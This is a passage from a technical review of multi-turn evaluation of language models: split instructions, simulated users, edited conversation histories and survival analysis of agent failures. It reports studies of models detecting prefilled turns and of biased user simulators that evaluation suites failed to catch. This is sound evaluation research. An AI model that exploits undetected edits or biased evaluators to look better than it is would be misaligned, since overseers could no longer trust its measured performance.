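All five models did better with ChatGPT-4o's replies in the history, by about 4 points on average. Xiang and colleagues suggest that good replies serve as examples, and that small models benefit most. In English, however, the gains varied more with model family than with size, since the larger Qwen model gained the most and the small Llama model gained little.

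Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen2.5-72B by 3.4 points with its own replies but lost by 2.9 with the preset ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the reversal might not hold with new characters. But preset replies clearly overstate how well these models would do on their own, especially the Qwen models.

### The same request inside and outside a conversation

*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's reply changes when a request comes at the end of a conversation instead of by itself. It takes requests from AlpacaEval, a single-prompt benchmark, and puts related questions before them, for up to eight user messages in total. The final request makes sense without the earlier ones. An older GPT-4 model wrote the earlier replies, so the design is scripted.

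Another language model, GPT-4.1, then compared each model's reply in the conversation with that model's reply to the single prompt. If the conversation made no difference, each reply would win half the time. The conversational reply won less often than that for every model except Qwen 3 8B, where it won 53.2% of comparisons. It won 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2, two of the other nine models.

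Comparing a model with itself removes differences in general ability, but the win rates aren't corrected for length. Judge models tend to prefer longer replies, so conversational replies could lose because they are shorter. Graf and colleagues also compared both kinds of reply with those of a fixed opponent and corrected for length. By that measure, the conversation changed the scores of seven of the ten models by less than 2.5 points. GPT-4.1's conversational replies won 42% of comparisons with its own single-prompt replies, but its score against the fixed opponent fell by 0.9 points. Length may therefore account for some of the apparent decline.

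The quality of the scripted replies mattered little. When the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, the win rates of six versions of one Olmo model changed by no more than 2 points, and their ranking stayed nearly the same. By contrast, *RMTBench* found that preset replies had a large effect, but it compared them with the model's own replies over a much longer conversation.

### Whether a model notices the edit

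A model might respond differently to an edited history because the edit looks unnatural. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect such edits, using harmless preferences such as whether a model favors indie games or blockbusters. They inserted text into the model's side of the conversation that argued for the option it normally rejects, then asked the model whether someone else had written any of its side. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on their form, and never flagged unedited text.

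Models rarely mentioned an edit unless asked. When the researchers replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and told the model to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned the change. But an edit can affect a reply even when the model doesn't mention it. In 28% of the trials with an invented earlier answer, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference and still said, when asked, that the invented answer was its own. A strong preference could produce this behaviour even if the model didn't suspect an edit.

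Writing style and formatting errors were major clues that a message wasn't the model's own. In one test, the evaluation software had left hidden tags in another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence. The running sum is safer because a bare number has almost no style. The inserted mistakes could still be unusual, for example if they are random numbers while the model's real errors are off by one digit.

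Sampling avoids most of these problems. At the turn of interest, the evaluator draws many replies from the model, picks one correct and one incorrect, and continues the session from each. The two histories are identical up to that turn, and the model produced both replies itself. This works only if the model sometimes makes the mistake being studied. For rarer mistakes, the evaluator can at least include a control edit that adds no information, though even that may have an effect. In the experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues, a neutral note made no clear difference in the planning grid but raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 6.7 points in the database tasks.

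### Simulated users add variance

In live sessions, evaluators often have another language model write the user's messages. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated user. The agent's success rate differed by almost 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user.

The choice of simulated user can also change how agents compare. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested four assistants that offer help without being asked. Their success rates ranged from 13% to 26% when the simulated user was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and from 11% to 44% when it was Qwen 3 4B, a much smaller model that accepted far more of their suggestions.

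As with the choice of judge model, more data of the same kind doesn't reduce this uncertainty. With $U$ simulated users and $N$ independent sessions divided equally among them, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{user}}}{U}+\frac{V_{\text{session}}}{N}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, and its success rate varies between simulated users with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 1,000 sessions and one simulated user, the usual margin of error is 2.8 points, but the margin when generalizing to other simulated users is 8.3 points. Dividing the same sessions among three simulated users lowers the latter to about 5.3 points. With only three simulated users, evaluators should also report the results for each one separately.

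Checking a user simulator's quality may not reveal a bias towards one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered simulated users so that they gave a selected agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but none of the three evaluation suites tested detected the bias.

Fixing the user messages, as *RMTBench* does, eliminates the variance between simulated users while still letting the model write its own replies. But fixed messages can't be adapted to answer a clarifying question or object to a mistake, so this design suits conversations in which the user's next message depends little on the model's last reply.

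## The same task given at once or over several turns

People often begin with a vague request and add the details as they go. An evaluator can measure how much this matters by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single complete message and once piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 15 models and is the most direct comparison of fresh-context scores with session outcomes. The sessions were live, meaning the models wrote all their own replies.

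### Splitting an instruction into pieces

In one of the tasks, a maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Since 8 melt per hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version has five pieces. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The others add, in order, that he is preparing for a fight with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. After four pieces, a sensible guess is three hours. If the model makes that guess, the guess is still in the context when the fifth piece arrives.

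Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions in this way, with 90 to 120 for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. They used five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | The baseline |
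| Concatenated | All the pieces as a list in one message | Against full: the rewording |
| Split | At most one piece per turn | Against concatenated: delivery over several turns |
| Recap | As split, then a last message with every piece | Against concatenated: the earlier conversation |
| Snowball | As split, but each message repeats the earlier pieces | Against split: reminders along the way |

The main experiment used the first three conditions and ran ten sessions for each model and instruction, more than 200,000 conversations in total. Concatenated prompts scored 95.1% as high as full ones on average, so the rewording lowered scores only slightly. Split sessions scored 39% lower than full ones.

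The 39% is a relative loss, averaged over tasks and models. The paper's introduction mentions a drop from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28%. For the 13 models with results on all six tasks, the published scores average 68 for full instructions and 41 for split ones. The loss was largest for database queries, where the average fell from 88 to 36. In maths it fell from 87 to 60.

Splitting the task did no harm when the model could handle each piece separately. In one test, GPT-4o translated a ten-sentence document that it received two sentences per turn. It scored 40.9 on a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 35.9 when it received the whole document at once.

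Laban and colleagues tested the recap and snowball conditions on four tasks with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

| Success rate | Full | Concatenated | Split | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8% | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% | 65.3% |

The recap results are the paper's best evidence that the earlier conversation itself does harm, because the last message contains everything in the concatenated prompt. The sessions still failing before the recap tend to have harder instructions, but this can't explain why the recap does worse than the concatenated prompt. GPT-4o-mini fails 49.6% of split sessions and only 15.6% of concatenated prompts. Even if every task that failed when concatenated had also failed when split, starting again in a fresh context would fix at least $(49.6-15.6)/49.6$, or 69%, of the failed sessions. If recap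 sessions go like split ones until the last message, the recap fixed only about $(66.5-50.4)/49.6$, or 32%. For GPT-4o the figures are 78% and 43%.

### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers also measured how much a model's results vary from one session to the next. For each instruction, a model has ten session scores $S_1,\dots,S_{10}$ between 0 and 100, from which they compute

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}S_i,\qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

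Here $\bar P$ is the mean. Aptitude, $A$, is the score the model reaches in its best sessions. Unreliability, $U$, is the difference in score between its best and worst sessions. Each is then averaged over instructions.

Suppose two models each summarize the same documents in ten sessions.

| | Session scores in ascending order | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 55, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63, 65 | 60 | 63.2 | 6.4 |
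| Model B | 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90, 90 | 60 | 90 | 71 |

With ten scores, the usual method puts the 90th percentile a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth. For Model A that is $63+0.1\times2=63.2$. The 10th percentile is nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second, or $55+0.9\times2=56.8$. The two models have the same mean score, but someone who uses Model B once could get an excellent summary or a useless one.

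Splitting the instructions over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly become less reliable, not less able. That conclusion depends partly on how the measures work. In four of the six tasks, a session can score only 0 or 100, so an instruction on which the model succeeds in two to eight of ten sessions scores 100 on both aptitude and unreliability. If the chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every instruction, aptitude would stay at almost 100 and unreliability would rise from about 12 to 96.

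For such tasks, the two measures mostly show how failures are distributed across instructions. A 60% success rate could mean that a model always solves six instructions out of ten and never solves the other four, or that it solves each of the ten in six sessions out of ten. Trying a failed instruction again usually works in the second case but never in the first. The results for split instructions are closer to the second case, which supports the paper's advice to start a new conversation when one goes badly.

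Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. This setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with full instructions. In split sessions, its unreliability was still about 30, even when the simulated user also had a temperature of 0. Language model software isn't perfectly deterministic at this setting, and small differences at turn 1 carry over into later turns.

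### Early answers

Laban and colleagues think models do badly partly because they answer too soon and then keep their wrong assumptions. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Every model scored higher when it first answered in the last fifth than in the first.

Task difficulty could produce this pattern even if early answers do no harm. Instructions with more pieces are probably harder, and they make sessions longer. If turn 1 of a four-turn session counts as 25% of the way through, only sessions with at least five turns can have an answer in the first fifth. The rule that a session stops at the first correct answer could also contribute. If the paper measures position against the session's actual length, a correct first answer always falls in the last fifth.

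Comparing early and late answers to the same instruction would control for difficulty. The researchers made a similar comparison for reply length by ranking each model's ten sessions on an instruction from shortest replies to longest. The fifth with the shortest replies scored 40.7 on average, and the fifth with the longest scored 35.6. This doesn't show that long replies lower scores, because a conversation that is already going wrong may lead to longer replies.

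In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) come closer to a causal test. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait or ask for details until it had all the information. Its accuracy on maths problems split over several turns rose from 44.7% to 55.6%, compared with 71.5% on problems concatenated into one message. The training examples also contained correct final answers, so waiting may not explain the whole gain, but answering early probably causes some of the loss on split problems.

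### The simulated user and the stopping rule

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the task, chose the one that best fitted the conversation, and rephrased it. In a manual check of 200 conversations, mistakes by the simulated user or the scoring software disadvantaged the tested model in about 2% of cases, far too few to explain the loss.

It is harder to say whether real users would cause a similar loss. The simulated user never objects to a wrong answer, though an attentive person might, and this probably makes the loss larger. But it also never changes its mind, and it always reveals every piece if the session lasts long enough. In an earlier study, people who had to pass on a complete task through a chat window gave all the details only 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues expect losses in real conversations to be larger than those they measured, which is plausible for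 users who leave things out but not for those who notice and correct mistakes.

The number of turns an instruction is spread over seems to matter less than whether it is split at all. The researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models were already much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

The stopping rule makes split sessions look better than they are. A model gets only one attempt at a full instruction, but in a split session it can try at every turn, and the evaluator ends the session as soon as an answer matches the key. With three independent attempts and a 30% chance each time, a model would succeed in 66% of sessions. It also gets full credit for a right answer that it might have spoiled at the next turn. Real users rarely have an answer key, so a score based on the final answer would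 be more relevant to them and probably lower. (Ending sessions at the first success also complicates any analysis of when they go wrong.)

### Does the order of information matter?

According to Laban and colleagues, models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". This claim of path dependence can be tested by giving models the same information in different orders and checking whether the outcomes differ. Comparing full with split instructions isn't a clean test, because the number of turns also changes.

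The split instructions would suit such a test well because the pieces after the first make sense in any order. In the study, however, the simulated user picked each piece in response to the conversation, so the order depended partly on how the session was going. An evaluator would have to assign the orders at random.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (September 2026), Lin, Li and colleagues gave models 290 short writing, planning and coding tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a clarification. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the review turns out to be about a failed software rollout, not a board meeting. To test the effect of order, they gave the models everything at once, the clarified information first, or the ambiguous request first.

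| Success rate | All at once | Clarified first | Ambiguous first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

Both models did worse when the ambiguity came first, by 7 and 10 points. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences. If each task ran once per version, the standard error of each difference would be about 4 points, treating the two versions as independent samples, so the 7-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be fairly weak evidence on its own.

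Lin and colleagues warn that a recency effect could overlap with path dependence. If models gave more weight to the latest message, they should do better when the clarification comes last, but they did worse. However, having the request right before the answer may also help. An experiment could separate these explanations by putting each order in its own single prompt, with no replies in between. If order mattered just as much there, the models' early commitments would not explain the difference.

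In another test, the researchers told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the answers no longer showed traces of the old interpretation. This fits the idea that models revise an old answer when they should write a new one. But the percentages would correspond to only 7 and 11 successes out of 40, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, including its own.

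In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) looked for a mechanism inside eight open-weight models, using dialogues in which a user makes a booking or a search and may change a detail along the way. Blocking the model's access to the place where the user first stated a value reduced the model's preference for that value by 14.7 units of log-probability if it was still valid, and by 6.3 if the user had since replaced it, so a replaced value kept some influence. In pairs of dialogues that differed only in a final cue about which of two values applied, Llama-70B chose correctly in both versions 72% of the time. The lowest figure was 3%, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

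### Newer models and other kinds of conversation

Most of the models in the 2025 study are now old. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested newer ones: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and Mistral Large 3. Its simulated users reveal details gradually, change details they have already given, and switch tasks. By the last turn, the request always matches the original benchmark question, and only the answer to that turn is scored.

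The researchers also tested each kind of change separately with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Of these changes, revealing the task gradually over three turns is the closest to the earlier experiment.

| Accuracy | GPT-5.1, all at once | GPT-5.1, revealed gradually | GPT-5.5, all at once | GPT-5.5, revealed gradually | GPT-5.5, all three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 98% | 97% | 99% | 96% | 80.5% |
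| Database queries | 72% | 72% | 80% | 76% | 71% |
| Web search | 49% | 45% | 65% | 46% | 57% |
| Software repair | 72% | 50% | 86% | 80% | 80% |

In maths, where the older models lost 27 points on average, these two lost 1 and 3. The experiments differ in their simulated users and number of turns, so the smaller losses may not be due only to better models. Switching tasks caused most of the remaining loss in maths, and by itself lowered GPT-5.5's score from 99% to 87.5%. The samples are small, with 100 web searches and 50 software repairs, so it may well be chance that GPT-5.5 scored lower on web search with gradual revealing than with all three changes together.

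Three models, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, repaired nothing in the sessions with all three changes. Tack and colleagues attribute such failures to agents reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching files. A score of 0% under that limit is weak evidence of how well a model could follow a changing request with more tool calls.

Conversations can also affect which documents a system finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) studied systems that search a document collection and pass the results to a language model. They ran 1.5 million conversations based on 750 questions with GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 Luna, two Llama models, Gemma-4-31B and five Qwen models. When the search used all the user's messages so far, splitting the question lowered the average score by 11.7%. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points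 on a 100-point scale.

The concatenated condition suggests a different explanation for that loss than the 2025 study gave. Averaged over seven search methods, rewording the question lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and delivering the pieces over several turns raised them again by about 0.6. Repeated searches gave the system more chances to find the right documents, and the scoring counted the best answer in each conversation. Without any document search, delivering the pieces over several turns lowered scores by 1.5 points. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

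In programming, requirements usually build up over a conversation. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 small tasks, each followed by seven requests such as adding input checks or caching. At every turn they reran the original tests, changing only how the tests called the code. On 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code passed fewer of these tests at turn 8 than at turn 1. In a sample of 384 failures, 56% came from conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, and 21% came from the model losing track of the context.

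The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Llama-3.1-8B. No condition put all eight requirements in one prompt, so the study shows that working code breaks during a conversation, but not how much less would break if the model received them all at once.

### Training that closes most of the gap

After the waiting exercise, Chen and colleagues added a second stage of training in *Found in Conversation*, using each model as its own teacher. The original model received the concatenated problem, while a copy went through the conversation. Training adjusted the copy until its probabilities for the words of the final answer resembled the original's.

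The share of the gap that training closes, the recovery rate, is

$$R=\frac{\text{split score after training}-\text{split score before}}{\text{concatenated score before}-\text{split score before}}$$

For Phi-4, this is $(82.4-61.2)/(89.4-61.2)$, or 75%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 76%, OLMo-2-13B 82%, and Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B 100%, but the score of Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, fell from 60.2% to 52.6% on concatenated problems. With a few dozen to about 200 extra examples, most of the gain carried over to database queries and tool calls.

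These results come from maths problems, models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the same cooperative simulated user as in the 2025 study. They still show that the loss depends on how the developer trained the model, so an evaluator can't predict a model's results in sessions by subtracting a standard 39% from its single-turn score.

### Do single-turn scores still predict the ranking?

A large average loss needn't change which model is best. If every model lost 39%, the ranking would stay the same. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order in both settings, and 0 means the two rankings have no relation.

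| Study and task | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, average of six tasks | 13 | 0.95 |
| Laban and colleagues, Python functions | 15 | 0.95 |
| Laban and colleagues, tool calls | 15 | 0.54 |
| Tack and colleagues, web search | 9 | 0.98 |
| Tack and colleagues, maths | 9 | 0.86 |
| Tack and colleagues, software repair | 9 | 0.67 |
| Tack and colleagues, database queries | 9 | 0.21 |
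| Ma and colleagues, turn 1 against turn 8 | 6 | 0.60 |

Single-turn scores are a good guide to how models rank over several turns when the models differ widely in ability, but a poor one when most have similar scores. Nine of the 15 models in the 2025 study got between 94% and 98.5% of tool calls right with full instructions, but between 33% and 72% when the instructions were split over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3%, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 95.0% to 71.0%.

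Some of the low correlations reflect noise. On the 100 database questions, seven of nine models scored between 72% and 77% in a single turn, and each score has a standard error of over 4 points, so their order would probably have changed in a second single-turn test too. Ma and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-V3 at turn 1 (90.2% to 87.6%) and its deficit at turn 8 (72.4% to 75.8%) are both small.

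Handa and Azad conclude that single-turn quality doesn't predict robustness in conversation. This is true of how many points a system loses, but the top systems in a single turn also came first in conversation. HippoRAG2, the search method with the best single-turn score, lost the most points when the search used the whole conversation and still finished first. 5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and led the language models in both settings. Lower in the ranking, Llama-3.3-70B was 5.1 points ahead of Gemma-4-31B in a single turn and practically level with it in conversation. Someone choosing by single-turn scores would have picked the best model here, but would have been misled about whether the larger Llama model was worth its extra cost over Gemma.

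## Measuring when a session first goes wrong

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their sessions. One makes its first serious mistake within three turns or not at all, while the other works well for 50 turns before its mistakes begin. Checking the first few turns would catch most of the first agent's failures, but the second agent would do better with shorter sessions. The success rate doesn't show this difference, so an evaluator also has to record the turn at which each session first fails. Medical researchers use survival analysis to study the time until death or relapse, and the same methods work with turns in place of months.

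### Hazard, survival and censoring

Let $T$ be the turn of the first failure. The hazard at turn $t$ is the chance of a first failure at that turn, given none so far. The survival function $S(t)$ is the probability of getting through turn $t$ without a failure:

$$h(t)=P(T=t\mid T\ge t),\qquad S(t)=\prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1-h(u)\right)$$

With a constant hazard, this is the $p^H$ formula from the running-sum task.

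Some sessions end without a failure because the user leaves or the session reaches a turn limit. Statisticians call these sessions censored because any failure would have come after the last recorded turn. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, which *Survival Analysis Part I* explains, counts each session until it fails or ends. It estimates the hazard at each turn by dividing the number of first failures by the number of sessions still at risk. The table shows the calculation for ten invented sessions with a limit of eight turns.

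| Turn | At risk | First failures | Ended without failure | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 67.5% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 67.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 54% |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 54% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 36% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 36% |

Five of the ten sessions failed. Counting the other five as successes would put survival at 50%, which is too high because three of them ended early. Leaving those three out would give two successes in seven, or 29%, but that ignores the turns they completed without failing. The Kaplan-Meier estimate is 36%, with a standard error of about 19 percentage points. More turns per session would hardly reduce that error, because each session has only one first failure.

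### First failures under repeated challenge

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied these methods to conversations in which a user keeps challenging a correct answer. Their data cover nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and 700 questions in 39 academic subjects. They kept only conversations that began with a correct answer, which left 36,951 turns. A conversation fails when the model first contradicts the correct answer, and is censored if that hasn't happened after eight challenges.

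Li and colleagues compared several statistical models. A Cox model lets the risk of failure vary freely from turn to turn, but assumes that a given predictor multiplies that risk by the same factor at every turn. Accelerated failure time models assume instead that predictors stretch or shrink the time to failure. These models ranked conversations by time to failure slightly better than the basic Cox model (0.874 against 0.861, where 0.5 is chance) and had about half its prediction error. The effect of one predictor also changed during the conversation. The researchers conclude that the risk of failure isn't constant.

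In a test on 140 conversations, 88 (63%) failed within eight turns, on average at turn 5.7. A constant hazard would have to be 11.6% per turn to produce that many failures, and the average failure would then come at turn 3.9, so the hazard seems to have risen. However, the prediction errors for turn 1 imply that roughly one conversation in eight failed at the first challenge, which is already as many as a constant hazard would produce. The paper therefore gives stronger evidence that the hazard changes than for any particular pattern of change. The Cox model's larger error isn't evidence that the hazard changes, since a Cox model doesn't assume a constant hazard.

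Li and colleagues' claim that cumulative drift is protective is also doubtful. Cumulative drift is the running total of shifts in meaning across the user's messages. In the quarter of conversations with the most drift, the median failure came at turn 4.2, compared with 7.8 or later in low-risk conversations. A running total is also a risky predictor of survival because it grows with every turn a session survives. If an analysis uses each conversation's total up to its failure, long survival will produce high drift regardless of how drift affects the model.

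The 140 conversations, 63% of which failed, were used to test an early-warning system. The system raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the failing conversations, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alert in 19% of the others. At the same rates, only about 17% of alerts would be correct if 5% of conversations failed.

### Agents that have to keep waiting

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes a reward of 1 and ends the session or continues to wait for a reward of 2 at the end. The researchers ran 84,540 sessions with eight models under 64 combinations of conditions. They varied the agent's persona (its age and how much it craved the treat), whether it saw what other agents did, and whether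 it had to question itself before deciding.

About 6% of agents took the reward at the first opportunity and about 18% took it at some point. The shape of the hazard differed between models:

| Shape of the hazard | Models |
|---|---|
| Nearly flat and low | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| High in the first few steps, then low | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek 3.1, GPT-OSS-20B |
| High at the start and again in the last six steps | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small |

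The paper describes Qwen3-235B's hazard curve both as nearly flat and as having an early spike. Only 15 of the 13,780 failures that the researchers classified came from GPT-4o-mini, which is enough to show that its hazard was low but not to show the shape of its curve.

The paper puts the median failure at around step 17, which is inconsistent with its own figures. Agents lasted 16.47 steps on average, counting the 82.4% that waited to the end. If those agents lasted 19 steps each, they contribute 15.7 steps to the average. The 17.6% that failed contribute the remaining 0.8, so they lasted fewer than five steps on average.

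To estimate the effect of each condition, Bogdanov and colleagues ran a logistic regression with one row per step. Using several rows from the same session isn't pseudoreplication in itself, because each row records only whether a session that has not yet failed fails at that step, and multiplying the probabilities of what happened at each step gives the probability of the whole session. But agents that watch one another in the same room are dependent, so the analysis should cluster by room in those conditions.

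Personas had by far the largest effects. The odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. Without the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard flattened. Mixing agents with very different risks can produce a hazard that starts high and then falls, even if no agent's own risk changes.

### A falling hazard when no session gets safer

Suppose half of all sessions have a hazard of 0.20 at every turn and the other half have a hazard of 0.02. The risky sessions tend to fail earlier, so safe sessions make up a growing share of those that remain.

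| Turn | Risky sessions still running | Safe sessions still running | Risky share of those running | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.110 |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 31% | 0.075 |
| 10 | 13% | 83% | 14% | 0.045 |
| 20 | 1% | 68% | 2% | 0.024 |

An evaluator who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that the model becomes more reliable as a session goes on. Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. A second model with a hazard of 0.10 in every session would look safer at turn 1 and more dangerous from turn 3 onwards. *Survival Models on Unobserved Heterogeneity and their Applications* reports that biologists have proposed this explanation for human subpopulations whose death rates cross unexpectedly with age.

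The same selection could affect the reasons that the waiting agents gave. Among agents that gave in during the first six steps, 43% mainly cited craving, compared with 16% in the last six. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as a shift over time. But child personas cited craving in 54% of their failures, and senior personas in 19%. If child personas account for more of the early failures than the late ones, the share citing craving would fall even if each persona's reasons stayed the same. Comparing early and late failures within each persona would show whether the reasons themselves change.

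### Frailty models and repeated runs

Statisticians account for such differences with a frailty, a random multiplier on a hazard that all sessions share. In the notation of *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, an individual with frailty $z$ has the hazard

$$h(t\mid z)=z\,h_0(t)$$

If frailties follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance $\theta$, the pooled hazard in continuous time is

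$$h(t)=\frac{h_0(t)}{1+\theta H_0(t)}$$

where $H_0(t)$ is the total baseline hazard up to time $t$. The denominator grows as frail sessions drop out, so the pooled hazard falls even when $h_0$ is constant. Sessions can differ in this way even if they all start from the same prompt, because their first replies differ. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* notes that even genetically identical laboratory animals in controlled conditions age in different ways.

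Fitting the model requires assuming a distribution of frailties. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the two-group example gives a pooled hazard of about 0.07 at turn 10 instead of 0.045. Frailty is also a single multiplier on the hazard, and *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that frailty models can't represent individuals whose risks peak at different times. A mixture of agents that give in early and agents that give in late would therefore need separate baseline hazards.

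With only one session per task, a hazard that falls during each session can produce the same data as a mixture of constant hazards. Repeated runs of the same task can tell them apart. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 20% per turn and the other half 2%. A single ten-turn run succeeds $(0.8^{10}+0.98^{10})/2$ of the time, or 46%. Two runs of the same task both succeed $(0.8^{20}+0.98^{20})/2$ of the time, or 34%. If all tasks were equally hard and the hazard fell during each session, with the same 46% success rate for single runs, both runs would succeed only $0.46^2$ of the time, or 21%.

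This matters for how people read the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, at which an agent succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) showed that a constant hazard per minute of human time fits METR's data well, and warned in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks would make the hazard appear to fall. In February 2026, after a new analysis of the data, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazards do fall.

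Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves like those in that analysis can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards can produce the same curve. Zhao instead uses repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, so the chance that both succeed should equal the success rate at double the length, as in the example above, where 34% is also the success rate for 20 turns. The matching length is more than double if hazards fall within a task and less than double if they rise.

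In Zhao's main analyses of METR's data, no 95% interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. Runs from different batches pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models in the first data release and three of the five strongest in the second. When the analysis included only tasks for which METR had measured human times, they pointed to a rising hazard for none of the ten strongest models. Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because tasks that take humans twice as long may be more than twice as hard for agents. To separate the effect of session length from that of task difficulty, an evaluator would have to run the same task at several lengths.

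### Averages over fewer and fewer conversations

Average scores by turn can mislead for a similar reason. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on 238 conversations from a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer patients' questions. The models answered the patients' original questions in order, with their own earlier answers in the context. GPT-4o compared each answer with the doctor's and scored it 0, 50 or 100.

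| | Turn 0 | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 238 | 238 | 238 | 109 | 61 | 40 |
| GPT-5's average score | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 (turns 3 to 5 together) | | |

GPT-5 seems to recover slightly after turn 2, but this may be because fewer than half of the conversations continue past that turn. Suppose 40 conversations score 70 at every turn, and the other 198 score 55 throughout and end after turn 2. The average would be 57.5 for the first three turns and then jump to 70, although no conversation improved. The model can't have caused any conversation to end, because the patients' messages were fixed before the test. But longer conversations may still involve different illnesses or more persistent patients.

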